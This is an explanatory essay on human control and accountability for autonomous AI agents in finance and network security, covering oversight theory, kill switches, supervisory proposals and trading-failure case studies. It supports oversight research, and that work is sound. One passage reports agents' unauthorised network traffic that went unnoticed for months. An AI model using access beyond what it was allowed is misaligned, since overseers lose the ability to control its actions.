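# Human control and accountability for autonomous AI agents in fast markets and networks

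## Why is speed a problem for human control?

Human control of AI agents means that identifiable people can block what an agent is about to do, stop what it has begun and answer for the result. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out through software tools. Finance firms and network operators want agents partly because they work quickly and run around the clock. Their speed also makes them hard to control, because an agent can place an order, move money or change a network setting in less time than a person needs to read what it proposes, and it can do this thousands of times a day.

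An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, which is often a different company from the one that developed its model.

### Agents and older trading programs

Automated trading is decades old. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides features of an order such as its timing, price or size. One common type of program sells a large shareholding gradually over a day, in proportion to how much everyone else is trading. People wrote that strategy and tested it on past data, and they can roughly predict what the program will do in given conditions.

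*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agentic trading systems from classical ones. A classical system executes a predetermined strategy by fixed rules. An agentic system would watch markets continuously, change its strategy as conditions changed and coordinate with other agents, in pursuit of objectives set by human managers. This describes a kind of design, and few firms run anything like it. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, gives a shorter definition in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), where AI agents are large language models with access to external tools, such as the ability to run code, use the internet or perform trades.

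In practice the boundary is blurry, and *AI in Trading* (2026), by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, describes a spectrum. Many firms already feed machine-learned forecasts of price and volume into execution programs that still split and schedule orders in the conventional way. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) divides the history into algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance, and argues that these stages differ mainly in how much of the work the machine does, and less in how clever the model is.

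That widening scope matters for control because it makes testing less complete. A tester can run the selling program through a thousand past trading days and see how it sells on each. With an agent that chooses its steps as it runs, the tester would see only a sample of what it might do.

### The path of an order

Take an invented trading agent that rebalances a £500 million fund through a broker. The fund manager wants 60% of the money in shares and 40% in bonds. After a good month for shares they make up 64%, so the agent has to sell £20 million of shares and buy bonds with the proceeds. The sale goes like this:

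1. **Decision.** The agent reads prices and holdings, works out the gap and drafts an order. The fund manager chose the target weights and the permitted securities beforehand, and can insist on seeing the draft before it leaves.
2. **Broker.** The order arrives at the broker's computers, where a program called a smart order router splits it into many small "child" orders and picks a trading venue for each. A person at the broker can still hold the whole order back.
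3. **Checks.** Each child order meets the pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can reject it before it reaches the market. Typical ones cap the order's size, keep its price within a band and limit the total position. Nobody looks at individual orders at this stage. The human contribution is a limit that somebody picked earlier.
4. **Exchange.** The exchange's computers match the order with someone else's. Until that moment the fund can cancel. Afterwards it has a binding trade.
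5. **Settlement.** Shares and cash change hands, one business day later for US shares and two for most European ones.

A fund that regrets selling shares can't use the wait before settlement to undo the sale. It has to buy the shares back at their current price.

FMSB emphasises the third step because its checks sit outside the AI layer. If the agent misreads a price feed and tries to sell £200 million instead of £20 million, each small child order may pass the size cap. But once the sales reach the limit on the total position, the checks will reject further orders, regardless of the agent's reasoning. They would not stop a wrong order that stays within the limits.

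### The path of a network action

The second invented agent guards a company's computer network. It can block traffic and withdraw people's (or programs') access.

Suppose that at three in the morning, monitoring software detects the payroll account copying files to an address it has never contacted. The agent checks the account's recent logins against known attack patterns and concludes that someone has stolen the password. It then sends commands to the firewall to drop all traffic to that address, and to the identity system, which keeps the list of who may use what, to disable the account and end its open sessions. Both systems check that the agent has permission and then make the changes, which can take effect within seconds.

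A person could have acted at three points. Before that night, an administrator decided which permissions the agent would have. The company could have required someone's approval after the agent reached its conclusion and before it issued commands. Afterwards, someone reading the log of changes can restore the old settings.

That last option is of limited use. If the payroll account was really sending a new file of wages to the bank, the agent has interrupted the payroll, and switching the account back on at eight o'clock restores access but doesn't get anyone paid on time. A firewall rule also applies as soon as the firewall accepts it, unlike an order, which can wait at the exchange for a buyer.

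### In the loop and on the loop

People who design oversight distinguish between a human *in* the loop, whose approval is needed before an action takes effect, and a human *on* the loop, who watches the agent act without approval and can step in. ESMA's survey also has a category for highly autonomous systems, "human out of the loop".

Whether a human in the loop is practical depends heavily on what counts as one action. Suppose the broker's router splits the £20 million sale into 400 child orders. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need over an hour, and prices would have moved long before they finished. But the fund manager could take a few minutes to approve the whole sale once and let the router split it, since a rebalancing can usually wait a few hours. A human in the loop is therefore feasible for this agent, provided that the person approves the overall sale rather than each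 child order.

The network agent is a harder case. If the alert is genuine, the copying continues while an administrator reads it, so the delay does damage. A company might reasonably let the agent block first and ask afterwards, at least where a mistaken block is easy to undo.

Volume causes a related problem even where no single decision is urgent. FMSB points out that a router's choice between venues may be simple, but the router makes such choices at great scale and speed. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes the same pattern in software engineering, where AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective.

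Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, concluded in her speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She offered no measurements, but the arithmetic of the 400 orders suggests that she is right about *every* action. People may still be able to approve the few actions that matter most.

### Three clocks

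Roughly speaking, an exchange's computers match an order in well under a thousandth of a second, and the fastest trading firms react to a new price in millionths of a second. A person waiting for a signal, who only has to press a button, needs about a quarter of a second. A program that sends one order every thousandth of a second sends about 250 in that time.

Human control depends on response time, the time from the first harmful action to an effective stop. This includes noticing that something is wrong, understanding it and deciding what to do. Those steps are harder than pressing a button and can easily take minutes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, according to an opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives, the main US share indices fell more than 5% in a matter of minutes, about as long as a careful person might take to work out what was happening.

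Agents built on language models are often slower than the programs they might replace, since one step of reasoning can take several seconds. A person watching a single agent could perhaps follow it. Control is still difficult because the routers and firewalls that carry out an agent's instructions run at machine speed, and because a firm can run hundreds of agents at once.

Organisations act most slowly. The Cambridge researchers asked companies that sell AI to finance firms how long it takes to go from procurement to full integration with a client. A third said three months or less and 66% said six months or less, while 11% reported more than a year. These are the sellers' own figures and cover purchases rather than emergency decisions, but they give some idea of how quickly a firm decides what it will let a system do.

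Meanwhile, AI models keep improving. Breeden cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests them, of the length of software task that the latest models can complete. That length was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four by 2024. At the later rate, it would nearly triple while a firm spent six months installing a system. If the firm then switched to a newer model, the limits it had set for the old one might no longer be suitable.

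### How far firms have gone

In June 2026 Breeden said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was FMSB's February review, which drew on discussions with practitioners at FMSB's member firms. They described AI mostly as small modules inside larger trading systems, under human supervision, and as far as FMSB understood, no one was using generative AI in direct trading. FMSB's members probably know their own trading desks well but are less likely to know what happens elsewhere. Retail traders, according to the piece in Advisor Perspectives, can build their own agents and might be more adventurous.

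ESMA's survey of EU firms in the third quarter of 2025 found a similar pattern. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development or experimentation. About 17% involved agents, mostly for internal work. Counting AI of every kind, only ten uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Firms classed 5% of all uses, and 10% of the agentic ones, as having a human out of the loop. However, at least a third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, so the sample is less informative about the big trading houses.

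A much larger figure also circulates, that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI. It comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 352 finance firms, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. The 52% includes every firm that described itself as at least piloting agentic AI, and more than half of those (29% of respondents) were only piloting. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, uses the word "experimenting", which seems fairer than the full report's "active adoption". Firms chose whether to take part and assessed themselves, and the researchers warn that those keener on AI may have been more likely to respond. The figure is also a poor measure of agent use in trading, because it counts a bank testing an agent to sort documents the same as one that lets an agent sell shares. Four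 of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were in the back office.

The best later evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the 80% is a share of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so it doesn't describe the whole sector. If the 2% is a share of the same 105 firms, it represents two firms.

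JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

These surveys cannot be compared to show a trend, because ESMA counted uses of AI while the other two counted firms, and each drew on a different sample. Only ESMA's survey and the British one are relevant to whether agents may trade, and in both, agents with that authority are rare.

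Agents may start making payments sooner. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations and that people still carried out the transactions, but that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate this last step. Legal 500 reports that, by October, applications to the FCA's testing programmes included several pilots of payments by agents. In November the FCA published guidance for firms, and The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator wants them to consider whether they should accept a payment instructed by an AI agent at all.

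## What must a person be able to do to be in control?

Laws and ethical guidelines on AI often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight. The adjectives matter because a person can be present, and even formally in charge, without being able to change what a system does. Philosophers, oversight researchers and scholars of public administration have each studied part of what that person needs beyond presence and formal authority.

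### Reasons and understanding

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Most participants accepted that humans should stay in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what this required of engineers or regulators.

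In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain what such control requires. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough. Someone in the loop may be unable to influence the most important parts of the process, or may know too little to influence them sensibly, as when the whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

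For a better account they turn to a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Their decisions can still have earlier causes. That makes the theory useful here, since it leaves room for a person to be responsible for something that a machine carried out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions, which they call necessary and don't claim are sufficient:

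- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace what the system did back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of how the system behaves and what it might do.

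Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. In the invented example of an agent that rebalances a £500 million fund, the manager has a reason to sell shares when they exceed 60% of the fund, and a reason to wait when buyers are so scarce that selling would sharply lower the price. The agent tracks both reasons if it slows down when buyers are scarce, but only the first if it sells regardless. Tracing fails if the vendor understands the model and the manager understands markets, but neither knows what the agent will do when buyers disappear.

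An agent could meet both conditions with nobody watching, because its design and limits can reflect people's reasons. This is attractive for systems that are too fast for people to follow. But tracking concerns how an agent would behave across all relevant circumstances, and tests can only sample these. It is also unclear whose reasons count. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves ask how to identify the relevant human in a given situation. For a fund, it might be the manager, the clients or the broker.

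Other researchers haven't settled on these conditions either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, counted 17 uses of tracing and 12 of tracking, but found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still fairly vague and contested in law.

### What the overseer needs

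In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the person instead of the system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask when a human can reliably do that. Their answer has four parts.

The overseer needs *causal power*, meaning the ability to make a change that matters. This excludes pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's input by default. An unattractive option still counts, so an overseer who can press "stop" has causal power even if doing so would halt an entire production line and they would rarely want to.

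The overseer also needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and follow through, which may be difficult for someone who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that their mind wanders. Finally, an overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to guard against unfair rankings and also hire the best candidates. These goals conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker. A fund manager whose bonus depends on returns faces a similar conflict if the agent's risk-taking has been profitable.

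Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so how much power or knowledge a person needs depends on the job. Time pressure can undermine several of the conditions at once. A person with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and if they have only a split second to override the system, they may not press the button in time.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that a reviewer can record a rejection of a software agent's action without preventing it. The review gives the reviewer causal power only if a mechanism enforces the decision. If the fund manager writes "do not sell" in a comment box and the order goes to the broker anyway, her objection is a pseudo-option, even though it is on record.

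Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. They therefore summarize effective oversight as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, a person who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a loss was neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for the loss. This seems mostly right, although a manager who knowingly accepts a role she can't perform arguably deserves some blame for accepting it.

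### Explaining and facing consequences

People can be morally responsible for their conduct without ever having to explain it to anyone. The standard account of the duty to explain is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a fund manager, the forum might be the firm's risk committee, a regulator or a court.

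Scholars disagree about whether the last element, possible consequences, belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes it because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Consequences only have to be possible, so a committee that asks a manager hard questions and then decides she acted well has still held her to account. They also don't have to be formal, and can include a damaged reputation or a veto of the actor's decision.

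Under this definition, a complete log of an agent's orders is useful evidence but doesn't make anyone accountable, because nobody has to defend what is in it. Bovens makes the same distinction between transparency and accountability in government.

He also distinguishes accountability from control. Accountability is only one form of control, since orders, laws and financial incentives can control people without requiring them to explain anything. It also works mostly after the fact. A firm could question its fund manager thoroughly after a loss she could not have prevented. Still, people who expect to be questioned tend to act differently, so accountability has some influence over their next decision.

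### Who can say no?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas into a practical proposal. They wrote it in October, after the heads of the largest AI laboratories had said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. They address it chiefly to those laboratories, which build the most capable models, though its questions also apply to hospitals, banks and other deployers. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

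The paper defines control as the practical ability of particular, nameable people or bodies to spot a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, and block, halt or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. Those people or bodies must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should. The shorter definition in the abstract includes the power to reverse a decision. The longer one omits this, presumably because some decisions can't be reversed. According to the paper, control over those decisions has to come before the point of no return.

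The paper distinguishes *technical* control, which is whether anyone can monitor and stop a system, from *institutional* control, which is whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A trading firm with an excellent kill switch but no agreement about who may use it has only technical control. The paper assumes technical control and focuses on institutional control.

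The authors put three questions to every organisation:

1. Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Recommending a pause doesn't count as saying no.
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must name who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement takes effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a way to stop the agent that people have used or have tested under independent observation. If they have done neither, the organisation should say so. For a fund, "we can disconnect the agent at any time" would fall short, while "On 4 March the duty manager disconnected it in a drill watched by our auditors, and the last order went out 40 seconds later" would be much closer.

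A high number of stops could mean that supervision was vigilant or that earlier decisions were bad, so the paper suggests that it is more informative to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

They propose a register for agents that keep running, in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey, run for a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but they advise treating the figure as rough.

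In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add an outside supervisor, funded independently through a pool that all participating laboratories pay into, with the authority to halt any action on a short published list. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. The person with this authority would not report to the chief executive.

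The proposal is modeled on bank supervision and acknowledges its failures. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. The proposed system would also start with less authority than bank supervision, because it would rest on contracts, and a laboratory facing a costly stop might withdraw from its contract.

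The proposal addresses speed with two published clocks. One measures how long a laboratory took to build a new generation of system, from the start of training to readiness for release. The other measures how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope a separate independent body had fixed in advance. The proposal doesn't call for checking to be quicker than building, or treat any particular ratio as safe. The concern is "review debt", in which a laboratory starts the next system before anyone has resolved the open questions about the last one. Each laboratory would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks must be complete before it takes the next step. As an example of delay, the proposal cites OpenAI, where engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July.

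If a vendor updates the model behind a fund's agent every month and a proper retest takes six weeks, the fund is always running an agent that it hasn't finished checking.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report no trial of their measures. They say that the governance theories they cite do not establish that the measures will work, and they call the older institutions they borrow from "principles, not proof". They also concede that no record helps when a system acts faster than a person can respond. This problem might be rare for a laboratory deciding whether to release a model, but it is normal for a trading agent, so the proposal is more helpful on who should have the authority to stop the agent than on whether that person could do so in time.

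### Five tests

Put together, these accounts suggest five things to ask about anyone supposedly in control of an agent:

1. **Can they know?** They need to see what the agent is doing, and understand it well enough to recognise a mistake while there is time to act.
2. **Can they refuse?** They can prevent an action before it takes effect, either case by case or through a rule they set beforehand, and the refusal is binding.
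3. **Can they stop it?** They can halt an activity that has begun, without having to persuade someone else first, and somebody has tested that the stop works.
4. **Can they undo it?** They can reverse the effects of completed actions at a tolerable cost.
5. **Must they answer?** They have to explain their conduct to someone who can question them and impose consequences.

The ability to "know" comes from epistemic access and tracing. "Refuse" and "stop" are both forms of causal power, the first before the agent acts and the second after it has started. "Undo" is included because stopping an agent doesn't reverse the actions it has completed. "Answer" summarizes Bovens's account of accountability.

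Some of these tests matter more than others. A person who can't undo an action may still have adequate control if they can reliably refuse it, and the ability to refuse matters more when the action is harder to reverse. Failing the test of knowledge is worse, because a person who can't tell when something is wrong has no good basis for refusing or stopping anything.

Two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, aren't on the list because they concern the individual more than how the job is set up. A tired or conflicted manager could still fail at a job that meets all five conditions on the list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers can't prevent a badly motivated person from overseeing badly.

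### Three ways to supervise the same agent

Suppose the trading agent correctly sets out to sell £20 million of shares, but the data feed that reports completed sales then freezes. The agent's figures still show too many shares in the fund, so it keeps sending sell orders at £2 million a minute. After ten minutes it has sold the correct amount, and every further sale is an error. Each order is small enough to pass the automatic checks, and the limit on the total position won't block further sales until they reach £100 million, which would take 50 minutes.

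*A named manager without a stop.* The fund's documents name a manager as responsible for the agent. Her screen takes its figures from a different source, and at minute 12 she sees that the fund has sold too much. She can't disconnect the agent herself. She phones the technology desk, but the engineer on duty wants permission from the head of trading, who is in a meeting. The selling stops at minute 32. By then the fund has sold £64 million, £44 million of it in error.

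Suppose an operator has a button that cancels every open order and disconnects the agent, but lacks the information to know when to press it. His screen shows how many orders have gone out and how many the checks have rejected, but not how much the agent was meant to sell. Everything looks normal, so he doesn't press the button, and the agent sells £80 million too much before the position limit stops it. If the firm added a warning light and told him to press the button when it came on, whoever chose the light's threshold would have most of the control.

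A manager who has both sees the problem at minute 12 and disconnects the agent at minute 13. By then the fund has sold £26 million, which is £6 million too much.

In each case the fund has to buy shares back to correct the mistake. If the price has risen by half a percent in the meantime, this costs about £220,000 for the manager without a stop, £400,000 for the operator and £30,000 for the manager with both. The actual costs would probably differ by more, since large sales push the price down and large purchases push it up.

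| Test | Manager without a stop | Operator without information | Manager with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuse | No, she can only comment on a planned sale | He can block an order but can't tell if it is wrong | Yes, for the sale as a whole |
| Stop | No, she has to ask | Yes, but he has no reason to use it | Yes |
| Undo | Only if the trading desk agrees to buy back | No authority to buy | Yes, at the current price |
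| Answer | Yes, mostly for other people's delays | He can say only that his screen looked normal | Yes, if someone can question her and act on the answer |

One person doesn't have to hold every power. If the firm's rules oblige the operator to press the button as soon as the manager tells him to, the two of them have nearly the same control, with a short delay, as a manager who has the knowledge and can press the button himself. Sterz and colleagues allow for responsibility to be shared in this way. The arrangement fails if no rule connects the person who knows with the person who can act.

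Even a person with both authority and information must be able to act in time. If the agent sold £2 million a *second*, it would finish the correct sale in ten seconds and reach the position limit in 50. The manager who had both took three minutes to stop the agent after its first wrong sale. With the same authority and information, she would now be too late to control any of what happened.

### Blame without control

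The main objection to naming a responsible person is that this person may be blamed without gaining any control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the backup pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known about problems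 with the plant's filters and had kept the reactor running. Like the man with the button, the operators had the power to intervene but lacked the information they needed. Unlike him, they used that power and made the accident worse, which shows that power without information can be dangerous as well as useless.

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 is more troubling. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the angle became too extreme for the computer to accept, then sounded again whenever the pilots lowered the nose, which made the right action seem wrong. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on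 the pilots' confusion. They gave less space to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace, or to the years of automated flying that had left the two junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

Elish chose these few cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Her subject is public blame, mostly in the American press, not legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame, not the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. So operators may be most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, as a trading loss can be.

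The usual reply is that responsibility should match control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include this among their design properties, saying that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. Jarmak gives the same advice to firms that run coding agents. For fast systems, responsibility should also match the information and time a person has, since authority alone would not have helped the man with the button.

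Rosenbacke and colleagues add some protections for the named person. Their record would also show who supplied the evidence, who objected and who overruled the objection. A review would then judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, whatever its outcome. At the fund, the manager without a stop would therefore answer for how quickly she noticed and raised the alarm, while responsibility for the £44 million would lie mainly with whoever decided that she should have no stop.

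This reply is right as far as it goes, but it has several weaknesses.

Flight 447 shows that the people responsible for a system can have control of it on paper but not in practice. The pilots had full authority over the plane and, by Elish's account, enough information to react. They could still have recovered for part of the descent. But they lacked practice, and their instruments didn't make the right response easy to see. Similarly, a manager at a firm might have a good screen and a working button but hesitate after two quiet years. To reveal this, a drill would have to test whether she notices the problem and decides what to do, not only whether the button works.

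Matching can also leave nobody accountable for part of the harm, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If the vendor, the broker, the manager and the person who maintained the data feed each controlled a small part of what happened, each can truthfully say that their part was minor. Bovens thinks it fairest to hold individuals accountable in proportion to what they contributed, but he notes that courts and regulators often hold the organisation accountable as a whole, so that they don't have to work out who did what. For AI agents, it is probably best to combine the two, making the firm accountable for the whole loss and individuals accountable for their own part in it.

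The firm decides which powers the manager gets, and it may find it convenient to have someone to blame. A junior employee can't easily refuse the title until it comes with the power to stop the agent. This is a good reason to have the outside check that Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on, and to publish who holds which power before anything goes wrong.

Even a fair match changes how people behave, sometimes for the worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let an error pass if they doubt they could justify the override. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. A fund manager faces something similar. If she stops a sale that turns out to be correct, the cost is visible and attributed to her, while letting the agent continue within its limits is easy to defend.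 The firm could ask her to briefly explain the alarms she ignored as well as the stops she ordered, which would even up the incentives somewhat but add paperwork.

*Don't blame me* (2026) offers a little experimental evidence about people who have an oversight role but no real choice. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. If managers react the same way, a manager who is named as responsible but can't refuse anything may not even feel responsible. But the experiment measured perceptions, and doesn't show that people with a choice would oversee a system better.

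Time is the hardest condition to meet. A firm can give its manager authority and better information, but it can't give them faster reactions. It can, however, slow the agent down, which Sterz and colleagues list among the design features that help an overseer understand what a system is doing. If the agent sold £200,000 a minute, the £20 million sale would take an hour and forty minutes, and a manager who needed three minutes to stop it would let through £600,000 of mistaken sales instead of £6 million.

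## Can a person step in soon enough?

Regulators have investigated some trading failures in enough detail to show, almost minute by minute, who could see the problem and when they acted. The three cases below, from 2010, 2012 and 2022, involved conventional programs rather than AI agents, but they are still useful evidence about agents because people react no faster now than they did then.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

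The official account of the 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for derivatives and securities. At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold the contracts as one block, given the order to a broker or managed it personally. Instead, the trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

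A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the program had no instruction to do so. When alarmed traders bought and sold more, the rise in volume made the program sell faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, according to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). It must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at about two and a half times the earlier rate.

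Anyone with a price screen could see the fall, though some of the quotes were out of date. ForexLive (2010) reports that from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more. The selling firm could presumably have cancelled its program at any point, but the program kept running until 2:51, when prices were already rising again, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

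The first effective stop was automatic. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. That is far too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but it was long enough for some of the selling pressure to ease and for new buy orders to arrive. Prices stabilised when trading resumed.

It's unclear how much the seller could have prevented by acting sooner. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". Worrying economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and buyers were already scarce when the big order arrived.

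### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In the days before 1 August, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market, but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the function. On 1 August, certain customer orders carried a marker meant for the new software, and that marker switched Power Peg back on.

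The first sign came at 8:01, when an internal system began sending e-mails that named the error to a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the faulty server began sending orders continuously. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up, but it was in an account that pooled trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

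Knight's technology staff could have disconnected the system from the market, but the SEC criticized the firm for giving them no clear guidance on when to do so. The staff looked for the problem while the orders kept going out, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, so further customer orders activated it there too.

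The SEC found that the attempted repair increased the harm, although its order doesn't say by how much. Staff understandably guessed that the new software was at fault, since the trouble had started on the morning it went live. But they tested that guess on the live market, when they could have disconnected first and looked for the cause afterwards.

The trading lasted about 45 minutes. Knight made 4 million trades, totaling 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

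### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup case is the closest of the three to a person approving an agent's proposal, because a trader saw the order and confirmed it before it went out. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader at the bank's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created an order for $444 billion.

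The trader did check the order. One field normally showed the order's total value, but the price feed behind it was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, says that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft. The warning about the order's total value gave no figure because market data was missing. The box offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The trader could press the second without reading further, and did so. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final box then showed the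 remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Selling began at 08:56:40. Within six seconds the system had produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over to another team six minutes before the mistake. Staff there saw European markets falling, phoned Citigroup's trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, but didn't initially connect the fall with the firm's own order. Another team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the matter at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

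At 09:07 the trader noticed that a risk screen that should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing fast. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million.

At Citigroup, 13 minutes and 50 seconds passed between the first sale and the stop, and it took more than ten of those minutes to notice the problem. At Knight, senior staff saw the position almost immediately but spent nearly all the time understanding it and deciding what to do. A faster stop button would have saved Citigroup a few minutes at most, while Knight mainly needed a rule requiring someone to disconnect.

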